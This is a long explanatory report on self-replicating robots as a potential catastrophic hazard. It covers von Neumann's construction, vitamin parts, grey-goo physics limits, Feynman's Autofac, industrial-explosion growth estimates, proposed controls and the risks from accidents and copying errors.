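# Self-replicating robots as a catastrophic hazard, and how they might be controlled

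## What self-replicating robots are and why people fear them

A self-replicating robot is a robot, or a set of robots and machine tools, that builds a complete copy of itself without human labour. Each copy can do the same, so the population keeps doubling for as long as energy and materials last. A replicator is any machine or organism that makes working copies of itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that people have lived among replicators, from bacteria to horses, for thousands of years.

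Mechanical replicators are attractive mostly for economic reasons. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020), a history of the idea, describes an owner who pays only for the first machine and then sees output grow exponentially. Possible uses it mentions include turning seawater into fresh water, building solar collectors and mining asteroids. People fear replicators because of this same ability to multiply. A machine that can copy itself without human help might also do so without permission, and its makers might not be able to stop it.

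### How a machine can copy itself

Many people once thought the idea of a self-replicating machine was incoherent. One objection was that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. Cars, for example, can't build the assembly line that made them. Another was that a self-copying machine must contain a description of itself. Because the description is part of the machine, it must also contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

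The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann answered both in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a machine sitting in a reservoir where ready-made elementary parts float in large numbers. About a dozen kinds of part would do, he reckoned. The machine has three working units:

- A constructor, A, which takes the description of any machine and builds that machine out of the floating parts.
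- A copier, B, which takes a description and makes a second one identical to it, without acting on what it says.
- A controller, C, which runs the other two in order. It has A build the machine in the description, has B copy the description, inserts the copy into the new machine and turns the result loose.

The three units together, called D, reproduce nothing on their own because they have no description to work from. Inserting a description of D, called I_D, gives the whole machine, E = D + I_D. E builds a second D, copies I_D and puts the copy inside the new D, making a second E.

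The regress never starts, because I_D describes only the three units and not itself. The machine uses I_D twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as an object to copy. The order of events isn't circular either, because D exists before anyone writes I_D, and adding I_D doesn't change D. As for the first objection, a larger product needs a longer description, so the instructions supply the extra complexity and the constructor need not already have it. Von Neumann did think the objection held for simple machines. He suggested that machines below some minimum level of complexity can only make things simpler than themselves, while those above it can make things at least as complex as themselves.

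Cells work in much the same way, copying their DNA and also carrying out its instructions. Von Neumann compared his description to a gene some years before biologists worked out how DNA replicates. He also saw two consequences that matter for safety. If the description covers another machine F as well as D, then E makes both copies of itself and F, which is what an industrialist would want. If a copying error changes the part that describes F, the machine still reproduces, but its descendants inherit the error and make something different.

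Von Neumann's proof is about logic and leaves out most of the engineering. It assumes ready-made parts, ignores fuel and energy and, as Taylor and Dorin note, includes no means of self-repair. How much this matters depends on how complicated the ready-made parts are. Freitas and Merkle recall a NASA study's example of a robot that could replicate very easily because it only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished twin. At the other extreme, they quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wanted a robot that mines iron ore, smelts it, casts its own nuts and bolts and assembles a replica from them. Whether a self-replicating machine is dangerous depends largely on how much of this work it can do itself.

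### Closure and vitamin parts

A replicating system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it supplies for itself. A component the system cannot make and must be given is called a vitamin part, by analogy with the nutrients an animal has to get from its food.

An everyday example is the RepRap, a 3D printer designed to print as many of its own components as possible. It can print its plastic parts, but not what the project calls "vitamins". RepRap's *Category:Vitamin* lists these as chips, motors, the power supply, wiring, steel rods, bolts and grease, among others. According to the same page, the printer also needs a person to assemble it.

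*Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, a study of the first RepRap, estimated that a redesign could soon let the machine make 67% of its own parts. Three new tool heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer, might eventually raise that to 94%. The motors, cable, heating element and some of the electronics would still have to come from outside. These percentages can mislead, because a printer that makes 94% of its parts but has no source of motors cannot produce a working copy of itself.

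The figure also depends on what counts as a raw material. The paper *RepRap* gives the example of a circuit board, where the raw material could be the etched board, the plain copper-clad board, or only the copper, glass and epoxy resin. Taylor and Dorin report that in 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse gave the name *Rahmen* (frame) to everything that the surroundings must provide for a replicator to work, including energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts. The less elaborate the frame a replicator needs, the more autonomous it is. The most autonomous kind is a free-living replicator, which finds its own energy and materials in the open environment and needs nothing from its makers. Many bacteria are free-living, but the RepRap is not.

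### Three things under one name

Talk of self-replicating robots tends to run three different things together.

A nanoscale replicator is a hypothetical microscopic machine that builds with molecular precision. In the "grey goo" scenario, also called global ecophagy, such replicators turn living matter into copies of themselves.

A macroscopic replicator is anywhere from the size of a small workshop to that of a factory. It would have to dig, refine, cast, machine and assemble, as heavy industry does now. People could see it and, in most cases, walk up to it.

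Another type is the factory that copies itself under human direction. It is a large macroscopic replicator, distinguished from others by human control. People decide when it copies itself and what else it makes, or they withhold something it needs. The self-growing lunar factory that NASA studied in 1980 is an example.

A risk that is serious for one of these may hardly exist for another. Taylor and Dorin expect molecular-scale research to produce significant results before work at larger scales does, and they think a runaway process would be harder to guard against when the machines are small. Freitas and Merkle see no need for free-living replicators, because a replicating factory in a closed, artificial environment could make and ship simpler products that do not replicate, such as medical devices. If they are right, directed factories could provide the economic benefit without the free-living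 machines that pose most of the danger.

### Where the worry comes from

The fear of self-replicating machines appeared first in fiction. In 1879 the novelist George Eliot imagined machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves and eventually displace people. Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac" comes closest to the modern worry. In it, a network of automatic factories keeps producing through five years of war. When the war ends, the survivors want to run industry themselves again, but they cannot tell the factories that it is over. Each factory keeps to its own territory, but the network as a whole has no such limit, and its search teams strip the country of one mineral after another. By the end, the network is launching the seeds of new factories into space.

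Dick's factories do the job they were built for, but their builders can no longer tell them to stop. They are not malicious or, in the ordinary sense, broken. They are ordinary in size and began under human direction, so the story is about the third kind of replicator and what happens when that direction fails.

Freitas and Merkle name the physicist Freeman Dyson as perhaps one of the first scientists to voice the concern. He did so in a lecture at Birkbeck College, London, *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*. Impearls (2002), a weblog that reprinted the lecture with his permission, gives the date as 16 May 1972. The lecture starts with a single "egg machine" that has the right computer program. The egg and its descendants grow into an industrial complex that can build cities, launch spaceships or raise chickens. Dyson thought that such machines, if used wisely, would in some sense permanently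 solve humanity's economic problems, in poor countries as well as rich ones, but that unwise use would quickly lead to ecological disaster.

He was confident that the programs would always remain under human control, but he didn't explain how. He expected people to restrict the machines on Earth, at least to protect the landscape. Self-reproducing machines could gather minerals from the oceans, for example, but he said we might prefer to leave that to corals and oysters. He thought the machines belonged on the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, where they could use sunlight and rock without endangering the Earth's ecology.

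In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler extended the worry to microscopic machines. He argued for molecular manufacturing but warned that artificial replicators tougher than natural bacteria could spread on the wind like pollen, outcompete the organisms around them and destroy the biosphere within days. The term "grey goo" comes from this scenario, which many readers came to treat as the only danger of self-replicating machines, especially after the computer scientist Bill Joy discussed it in a widely read essay in 2000. Drexler later concluded that molecular manufacturing does not require free-living replicators.

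### The argument in steps

Without the stories, the case for treating self-replicating robots as a catastrophic hazard goes like this:

1. Copying is cheap. Once one working replicator exists, the next costs its owner very little, because the machine does the work.
2. Growth is exponential. Ten doublings turn one machine into about a thousand, and thirty turn it into about a billion.
3. One careless or hostile builder is enough. A population can start from a single machine, so the caution of everyone else does not prevent it.
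4. Recall may fail. By the time anyone notices, the copies may be too many, too scattered or too small to collect, and they may not respond to an order to stop.

If all four hold, a single release could do damage on a catastrophic scale, and nobody would get a second attempt at preventing it.

Some steps are more secure than others. Step 2 is simple arithmetic while supplies last, but it doesn't specify how long each doubling takes. Step 1 assumes high closure, because a machine that needs a bought motor for every copy costs at least as much to copy as the motor. The strength of step 3 depends on how hard the first replicator is to make, since far more people could build one in a garage from a downloaded design than could if it required a national space programme.

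The differences between the machines matter most at step 4. Whoever supplies a vitamin part can stop supplying it. The roboticist Hod Lipson makes this point about present-day machines in Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, saying that runaway replication is not an issue as long as people have to build the parts. The full argument therefore applies to free-living replicators of any size. It applies to a directed factory only if the direction breaks down or someone removes it on purpose.

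No machine yet copies itself from raw materials. The robots that Science News Explores describes can assemble others like themselves, but only from ready-made parts. In 2020 Taylor and Dorin wrote that most work on physical self-replicating manufacturing machines was at the stage of concepts and prototypes. They expected significant progress over several decades and saw technical and economic barriers but none in principle. They also thought the rewards for succeeding first were so large that we must assume someone eventually will. Their forecast is reasonable, but the hazard is still in the future.

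### What people propose to do about it

The proposed responses differ most in how much they forbid. This report lists them from least to most restrictive, an order not taken from any source.

Surveillance is the least restrictive control, because inspectors or sensors look for illicit replicators and leave everyone else alone. An active shield is a standing system of sensors and defensive machines that also destroys the replicators it finds.

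Other limits can be built into the machines. A security chip is tamper-resistant hardware in a robot or fabricator that blocks, limits or reports unauthorised copying. In a broadcast architecture, the replicators do not hold complete instructions, and they stop when an outside signal stops. Under either arrangement, people could own and use replicating machines but not copy them at will.

Bans on particular designs are more restrictive. Taylor and Dorin quote Freitas and Merkle's recommendation that the law prohibit any artificial self-replicating machine that is not inherently safe. For capable robots in general, the policy research organisation RAND lists bans on certain combinations of capabilities as a possible measure, but warns that few if any comprehensive restrictions of this sort would avoid harming economic competitiveness. The most restrictive option is relinquishment, a deliberate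 decision not to develop the technology at all.

The remaining proposal is to build a friendly AI, meaning a very capable AI that reliably acts for humanity's good, and let it manage the replicators. In a 2022 notice on his essay *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, Sotala remarks that nobody uses the term "friendly AI" any more, and the usual term now is "aligned AI". This proposal fits the scale badly because it might require no prohibition in advance. The AI would watch the replicators and stop them itself when necessary, and it would largely decide how much to forbid.

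## How fast they could multiply and what would slow them

A population of replicators that copies itself at a steady pace grows according to a short formula:

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

If the number of machines doubles every T, then N₀ machines become N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T) after a time t. The time needed to reach any number N is therefore t = T · log₂(N/N₀). Starting from one machine, any design needs about 30 doublings to reach a billion, so the time this takes depends only on T.

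| Doubling time | From one machine to a thousand | From one machine to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 5 weeks | 1 year | 3 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 15 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
| 5 years | 50 years | 150 years |

A bigger start helps less than a shorter doubling time. Someone who begins with a thousand machines instead of one saves only ten doublings.

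The formula assumes that every machine goes on copying forever. Freitas and Merkle point out that real machines would wear out, or their owners would switch them to other work. Wear matters little unless it comes very early. If each machine makes seven copies before it fails, the population still grows 1.99-fold per cycle instead of doubling. If each makes only two, it grows 1.62-fold, and 30 cycles produce about two million machines rather than a billion. The assumption that T stays constant is shakier, because it requires energy, materials and bought parts to arrive twice as fast after every doubling.

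### The Autofac, a workshop in a cubic metre

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, by the engineer Carl Feynman (2024), describes a macroscopic replicator in enough detail to test. He calls it the Autofac, after Philip K. Dick's story. It is a 50 kg metal shed about a metre across. It contains a two-armed robot 30 cm tall, a small mill and lathe, a tool grinder, an oven for hardening steel, and attachments for winding motors and making ball bearings. An AI in a distant data centre would run the shed over Wi-Fi and ask a person for help when it got stuck. Between copies, the Autofac would earn money by making metal parts to order.

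To get a second Autofac, the owner feeds a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts through the front door of the first. The machine builds another shed against its back door, works inside it for about a month, and leaves a finished Autofac and a can of scrap. Feynman expects each machine to make at least seven copies, enough that wear would barely slow the growth in their numbers.

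His estimate of the copying time starts from the price of the machines in a full-size workshop. He subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as wages, which comes to about a year of one machinist's work. A professional machinist he asked gave a similar figure, though Feynman calls this weak evidence. He then makes three adjustments:

- He multiplies by 1/5 because the tools are a fifth of normal size.
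- He multiplies by 1/4 because the machine never sleeps or rests.
- He multiplies by 2 because the robot is clumsier than a person.

The result is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The adjustment for size is the least obvious. Shrinking a workshop fivefold in every direction cuts its volume and weight by a factor of 125, from 6,250 kg in 125 cubic metres to 50 kg in one cubic metre. The tools have 125 times less metal to cut. If they move at their old speed, they take chips with a twenty-fifth of the cross-section, so they cut 25 times less metal per minute and finish the job in a fifth of the time.

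If the number of Autofacs doubles every five weeks, it doubles about ten times a year. Feynman imagines putting the first one on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, and having a thousand after one year and a billion after three. He estimates that a billion would amount to about a third of the Earth's industrial capacity.

The arithmetic is right, but the machines would be hard to supply. Each Autofac draws 3 kW continuously, so a billion would need 3 TW, almost as much electricity as the whole world now generates (roughly 3.5 TW on average). Half of that supply would have to come online in the last five weeks, when the population grows from half a billion to a billion. Feynman wants the Autofacs to build windmills but says he hasn't worked out what tools and materials that would take. He also thought a windmill's output rises with the fifth power of its height, which would favour a few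 giant ones. A reader put the exponent at about 2.4, because the swept area grows with the square of the height and the wind is only slightly faster higher up.

Steel is the next difficulty. A steel mill can't shrink with the rest of the workshop, because a small pool of molten steel loses heat too quickly. Feynman guesses that one mill could supply 15,000 Autofacs, so a billion Autofacs would need about 67,000 mills. His five-week figure doesn't include the time to build them.

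Each new Autofac also needs a "starter pack" of vitamin parts, about a kilogram of things an Autofac can't make, such as electronics, copper wire and grinding wheels. A billion packs would weigh a million tonnes, and people would have to deliver half of that in the last five weeks. The kilogram seems to leave out lubricant and cutting fluid, which Feynman puts at 6% of the input by weight, or another 3.6 kg per machine. Ordinary factories would have to double their output of vitamin parts every five weeks. Long before there were a billion Autofacs, they would be multiplying only as fast as those factories could expand.

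If the number of machines doubles every year, the same project has eight after three years, together drawing 24 kW. It takes 30 years to reach a billion. The last doubling still needs 1.5 TW of power and half a million tonnes of starter packs, but industry has a year to provide them.

### What engineers said about it

Most engineers who read the proposal thought that Feynman had made the workshop too simple. One said that steel-cutting bits wear out and are a major cost. Feynman replied that the Autofac could use hardened steel bits, as workshops did before carbide. When a bit wore down, the machine would soften it in the oven, cut a new edge and harden it again. Another engineer answered that this steel contains uncommon metals and that industry moved to carbide for good reason.

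Alloys raised a similar problem. Feynman thought he could manage with cast iron, one hardenable steel and a neodymium alloy for the motor cores. A reader pointed out that the neodymium alloy is for permanent magnets, whereas motor cores need a special electrical steel in thin, insulated sheets. Correcting this small mistake is easy, but it adds another material and another process to the list, and anyone working out a real design would probably find many more like it.

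Electronics are the largest gap in what the Autofac can make. It cannot make chips, circuit boards, camera sensors or motor controllers, and Feynman puts them in the starter pack instead.

Feynman had a better answer to the problem of precision, which is that a line of machines would soon fail if each were slightly less accurate than its parent. He said that toolmakers worked out between 1750 and 1840 how to make precise tools from less precise ones, and that each generation of Autofacs could use the same methods.

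The broadest objection was economic. People buy plastic housings and carbide bits because they are cheaper, so a workshop that does without them wastes effort. Feynman accepted the inefficiency. He said he wanted the shortest possible copying time and needed only to make products worth more than their inputs.

None of this rules the machine out, but most of it lengthens T. A commenter on a later essay, *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, guessed that copying everything in a machine shop would take about five years, even without the electronics and other parts that the shop can't realistically make. If that means five years of one machinist's work, Feynman's adjustments reduce it to six months. If the speed-ups fail, T is five years and reaching a billion machines takes 150 years. Feynman himself expects the first Autofac to take a large project and many years.

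### Why small replicators copy faster

The 1/5 in Feynman's estimate follows a general rule. A smaller machine's arms travel a shorter distance in each operation, so if they move as fast as a larger machine's, its copying time shrinks in proportion to its length. Weight is proportional to the cube of length, so a replicator a thousand times lighter would be a tenth as long and should copy itself ten times faster. Small objects also have more surface area for their weight, so they can take in material and energy more quickly.

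Living things follow a slightly weaker rule. Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine real or proposed machines, and fitted the line

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ · M^(1/4)

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. A replicator 10,000 times lighter copies itself ten times faster. For a 50 kg machine the line gives about a year and a half, so Feynman's five weeks are some 16 times faster than the trend.

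The machines scatter widely around the biological line, so that isn't a refutation. NASA's 100-tonne lunar factory was planned to copy itself in one year, compared with ten on the line, while Freitas's proposed 443-tonne replicating space probe would have needed almost 54 years. Low closure makes copying faster. A small Lego robot copied itself much faster than its weight would suggest because it only had to put together a few ready-made parts. Freitas and Merkle say that nobody has yet worked out the exact law for machines, and they offer the biological line as a benchmark.

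The scatter is small compared with the difference between the largest and smallest machines. Autonomous machines a metre or more across should take months or years to copy themselves, while nanoscale replicators, if anyone can build them, should take minutes.

### What would limit grey goo

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was a first attempt at a quantitative check of Drexler's warning about microscopic replicators. Freitas assumed that someone could build them, though he thought it would take long and deliberate work and was very unlikely to happen by accident.

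Freitas's smallest replicator contains about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. It has two arms that each perform about a million operations a second, which suggests it could copy itself in around 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. Freitas also considered arms that move a hundred times faster, but they would run so hot and make so many errors that he thought the replicator probably couldn't copy itself in one second.

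One model gives the total mass of replicators as M(t) = M₀ · e^(t/τ), where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the copying time. This is faster than doubling once every τ because the model assumes that each new part starts working before its machine is complete. All living things together contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon. If τ is 100 seconds, one replicator and its descendants could turn all of that carbon into copies in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

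No real population could keep that up, partly because replicators would have to travel. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would need about a month to cover the globe from a single site, so a laboratory accident could not spread them worldwide in hours. Distance gives much less protection against an attack launched from many sites at once. The spread would take six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites and 40 minutes from a million.

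A shortage of materials could also slow replication. The designs Freitas looked at use eight chemical elements, and a replicator can copy itself only as fast as it can collect whichever is in shortest supply. Sulphur makes up 4 to 8% of those designs by weight but only 0.2% of a human body, which could slow copying by a factor of up to 41. Freitas thought a careful designer could avoid some other shortages, such as those of phosphorus and nitrogen.

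Energy would limit where the replicators could live more than how fast they could grow. Plants and animals contain both carbon and fuel. The living matter on a square metre of land holds about ten times the energy that sunlight could deliver there in a working day. Ordinary rock contains very little usable energy, so the Earth's crust is not at much risk. Diamond-like machines hold more chemical energy than the plants they would consume, so some of the carbon from the dead plants would end up as carbon dioxide instead of robots.

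The tightest limit is waste heat. Freitas expected that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules, and the Earth can only shed that heat by radiating it into space. If the average temperature is not to exceed a value Θ, the last doubling must take at least

t_last = E / (4πR²εσΘ⁴ − P)

E is the heat that the last doubling releases, R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and P is the heat arriving from the Sun. The denominator is the heat that the replicators can add, which is what the Earth radiates at temperature Θ minus what it gets from the Sun. His model starts from an average temperature of 281 kelvin, or 8°C.

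| Average temperature during the last doubling | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C (4 degrees warmer) | 19 months |
| 27°C | 4 months |
| 100°C, at which living things boil | 12 days |

Heat also slows growth. Once the replicators reach the heat limit, they can add only a fixed number of kilograms per second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas calculates that with a temperature ceiling of 27°C, the population can grow at full speed until it weighs 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of living matter. That takes less than two hours if distance doesn't slow the spread. The 17 further doublings needed to equal the mass of all living matter take about seven months.

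He gives a total of 20 months for the case of 4°C of warming, which is close to the amount he thought climate monitoring would detect immediately. That figure seems to count only the last doubling. If calculated by the method he uses for the 27°C case, the whole process would take about twice as long.

Fast replicators would heat the planet enough to be obvious. Very slow ones would avoid this, but they would have to consume living matter faster than it regrows. Freitas puts regrowth at between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year. He concluded that every scenario he examined leaves time for vigilant monitors to notice and respond.

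Some of his scenarios leave much less time than others. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* also covers replicators that begin by feeding on something other than living matter:

- "Grey plankton" would grow on the carbon in seabed methane and then move onto land. Thermometers could pick up its heat when the whole population weighed about 20,000 tonnes, less than a billionth of the carbon available to it.
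- "Grey lichen" would build itself from rock and run on sunlight. It would need at least 2.6 years to match the weight of all life on land.
- "Grey dust" would float in the air, make itself from atmospheric gases and block the Sun. In the fastest case it would dim sunlight by 1% after 1.85 days and block it completely 3.5 hours later. After that the particles would shade one another and growth would stop being exponential.

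He thought the hardest case was an attacker whose replicators multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. Such an attacker doesn't have to convert the biosphere into more replicators, so the heat limit gives much less protection.

Critics answered within weeks. The programmer Hal Finney, in a message quoted in Michael Lorrey's *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), said the 20-month scenario made no sense because people were bound to notice the replicators eventually. He also objected that Freitas had matched extremely advanced defenders against crude attackers that used energy less efficiently than green plants. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) agreed in the same discussion. In his own message, Finney (2000) doubted that anyone could build grey dust at all, because most designs need heavier elements than air provides.

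The complaint about efficiency is strong because Freitas's times are proportional to the heat released per kilogram. By his own figures, living things take in about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Replicators that efficient would finish in less than three months instead of seven, and at 10 megajoules per kilogram they would need about three weeks. He calculated that at 0.1 megajoules the last doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds, though nobody had a design that came close. The heat limit comes from basic physics and is hard to dispute, but the seven-month estimate depends on a guess about how efficient the replicators' chemistry would be.

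### Whether larger replicators matter as much

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that the danger doesn't depend on whether nanoscale replicators are possible, though its author suspects that something like Drexler's machines is. The paper argues that a robotic factory that copies itself without human help is plainly possible, and that such factories would be enough to replace human industry. At Feynman's rate of one copy every five weeks, they would take a few years to become frightening. Someone could also make the first batch in secret, or in an ordinary factory, so that the population was already large when anyone noticed it.

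Macroscopic replicators need no new chemistry, which supports this view. A commenter on the essay who had followed Freitas and Merkle's work on building with diamond said that it went poorly for years and then petered out because diamond surfaces were so hard to work with. The same commenter fully expected robotic factories to work but thought people would notice them. Another commenter objected that machine shops depend on the world economy for most of what they use, and asked why self-sufficient replicators should arrive without a long stage in which machines copy most of themselves and buy the rest.

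The essay is persuasive about how far growth could go but weaker on how long it would take, which matters most for stopping a runaway population. A nanoscale population might spread from one laboratory to the whole world in about a month. A macroscopic one that doubled every year would take decades to grow from a single machine, and it would need mines and power stations that anyone could see.

But macroscopic replicators could start from the whole of present industry rather than a single machine. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider this case in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from the research group Forethought. They ask what happens once AI can do all the thinking that production requires. Whole sets of factories would probably copy themselves together as a directed system, like the one in NASA's lunar plan, rather than each robot copying itself. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle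 thought that large replicators made little commercial sense, partly because the owner would have to pay skilled operators for 2 to 20 years while the factory grew, but cheap AI would remove that wage bill.

Forethought's model has three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, the best firms produce about 3 times the average, and office workers who move into manual jobs might double the workforce. Multiplying these gives a one-off gain of roughly tenfold. The estimate is loose because the best firms presumably do well partly by having the best workers.

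In the second stage robots replace the workers and the doubling begins. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year, using two methods:

- They compare what factories produce with what factories are worth. US manufacturing turns out about half the value of its buildings and machines each year, so it would need two years to duplicate them. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.
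- They ask how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 humanoid that works day and night at twice the average pace does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. New factories take longer than that to build, which pushes the figure up to a year or two, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one.

They trust the payback method less, and at one point they say only "a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

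They also expect the doubling time, T, to shrink, because products get cheaper as factories make more of them. They guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose T starts at one year and halves after every third doubling. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. The total never exceeds six years, however many doublings it includes. No physical process can keep doubling without end in a finite time, so some limit would have to slow the growth first.

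Davidson and Hadshar's third stage tries to find that limit. Tiny machines would do the building, and living things give a rough idea of their speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the shortest doubling time robots could reach. The comparison shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but it doesn't show that an industrial economy can, because animals don't need to build things like steel mills to reproduce.

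### Checking the one-year figure

The most thorough follow-up is Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses official US tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. From these he calculates how fast the whole system could grow if robots did all the work and every product went into making more factories, machines and robots. He assumes no new technology apart from automation, and that plants run round the clock except for realistic stoppages. Each row of the table below adds another factor that slows growth.

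| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output goes to people instead of growth | 0.32 | 26 months |

The growth rate g is continuous, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by g. Construction delays slow growth because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy keeps growing. If buildings tied up capital for two years before they came into use, that delay alone would cut g from 0.79 to 0.49.

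Ores would slow growth only slightly, because mining is a small part of industry. One reader of the series objected that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy, and gold is important in electronics. Energy is a bigger constraint. Binder finds that growing the economy fourfold would nearly exhaust the world's oil, and that relying on solar panels and batteries at 2030 prices would lower the rate from 0.79 to 0.45.

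Energy also sets a firm lower limit on T. In a later part of the series, Binder gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day. The panel needs ten days to produce as much energy as was used to make it, so T can't be shorter than ten days in an economy that runs on such panels, even if nothing else limits growth. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* had similarly objected that its estimate might be well below the true minimum for solar-powered factories.

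Growth in the first years would be slower than the table suggests, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if general AI arrived now, total output would take several years to double, while electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He also doubts that a few jobs that are hard to automate could hold back overall growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

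Binder and Forethought agree on roughly a year, but their estimates are not independent, since Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder, among others, for suggesting the method they trust more. Both estimates also depend on general AI, which Binder says is still not close, and on owners who reinvest most of what they make in further growth. Someone who shared Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum liked the analysis but thought it showed only that such an explosion is possible, and very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the tables can show how fast factories could copy themselves but not whether anyone will build the robots to run them or let them multiply at full speed.

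## Why free-living replicators would be hard to control

The owners of a directed factory can slow it down by withholding power, parts or permission. A free-living replicator needs none of these from its makers, so they would have to find and destroy the machines. Even if a clean-up destroys 99.9% of a population, ten doublings bring it back to its old size. That takes ten years for machines that double every year, but about 17 minutes for nanoscale replicators that copy themselves in 100 seconds and have enough to feed on.

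Control could fail because someone releases replicators by accident or on purpose, because copying errors change machines that were safe at first, or because states build replicators to gain power over one another. A remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. For example, good engineering prevents accidents but doesn't stop an engineer who wants to do harm.

### Accident

Drexler's original warning was largely about accidents. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the consequences of molecular manufacturing, later argued that nobody could make grey goo by accident at all. Freitas and Merkle reproduce its list of five capabilities that a nanoscale replicator would have to combine in one small package:

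- **Mobility:** it must be able to travel through the environment.
- **Shell:** it needs a thin barrier that keeps out ultraviolet light and a wide range of chemicals.
- **Control:** it must carry a complete set of blueprints and the computers to read them, which would take up a lot of room even at this scale.
- **Metabolism:** it must break down whatever chemicals it meets into simple feedstock.
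- **Fabrication:** it must turn that feedstock into more nanoscale machinery.

A nanofactory, a machine that makes products with molecular precision, would need tiny fabricators, but these would stop working if someone removed them from the factory or unplugged it. Giving them the other capabilities would take a great deal of deliberate engineering. The Center therefore concluded that developing and using molecular manufacturing carried "absolutely no risk" of accidental grey goo. It did not think the laws of physics ruled out grey goo, but it expected the danger to come from someone combining the five capabilities on purpose.

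The argument works well for a nanofactory, which doesn't need to protect itself from the environment or process raw materials found there. It doesn't cover a replicator that someone designs to live outdoors and then loses. This kind of accident is more likely with macroscopic replicators, because some useful jobs require machines that can operate unattended. Dyson's egg machines, for example, were meant to run on the sunlight and rock of other worlds.

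Freitas and Merkle regard accidents as the least problematic danger of a new technology, partly because companies want to avoid lawsuits. They compare the likely response to firefighting, which ranges from kitchen extinguishers to fleets of air tankers. But a fire goes out when it has burned the fuel around it, while a mobile replicator can leave to find more. Fire services also had centuries of small fires to learn from, and there may be no such chance with replicators because the first escape might be the worst.

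### Inherited error

Von Neumann saw that a self-copying machine could pass an error on to its descendants. Some people think replicators would be dangerous because errors that help a machine copy itself would spread by natural selection.

Small faults could make free-living replicators hard to control. In one example, someone builds a macroscopic replicator and programs it to go one kilometre west, make one copy and start again. A cosmic ray then deletes the "k" in "km" from one machine's instructions. That machine makes a copy every metre, so it and its descendants produce a thousand machines over a distance that should hold one. Another machine gets a defective compass magnet and starts a line of replicators heading north, where nobody is waiting to switch them off.

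The usual reply is that engineers can prevent copying errors much better than biology does. They can store the blueprint in something more reliable than DNA, add error detection, and encrypt the whole file so that one wrong bit scrambles everything. One way to detect errors is a checksum, a number calculated from the blueprint. Each machine recalculates it before building anything and stops if the result differs from the original. A random error gets past a good 256-bit checksum about once in 10⁷⁷ times.

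Even in a grey goo scenario, a blueprint error would be very unlikely to go unnoticed. Turning all the carbon in living things into Freitas's smallest replicators would produce roughly 6 × 10³² of them. If every one received a damaged blueprint, the chance that any error went unnoticed would be less than one in 10⁴⁴.

A checksum can't detect a bad compass magnet, but it hardly needs to, because the blueprint still describes a good one. The faulty machine's offspring should get a good magnet and turn west again. The exception is a fault in the tools that make the next machine's tools, which could get worse with each generation. Feynman had to deal with this problem in his Autofac.

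A software experiment shows what happens to errors without such a check. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built small AI models that reproduce by writing a program, which trains a new model to write the program in turn. Hintze followed one line for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors and could not reproduce, because almost any change to a working program breaks it.

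Hintze then added comments, which the computer copies but never runs. An error in a comment did no harm, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it. In further experiments, selection improved small models of this kind and adapted them to narrow niches. Fragile instructions therefore remove most errors but not all. The missing "k" could survive because the program still runs with the wrong number.

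A competent designer who worries about mutation can make it negligible by accepting some loss of performance. A careless designer might not bother, and a hostile one might want the machines to evolve. The danger from mutation therefore depends on who builds the replicators, and it is a weak reason to fear them in general.

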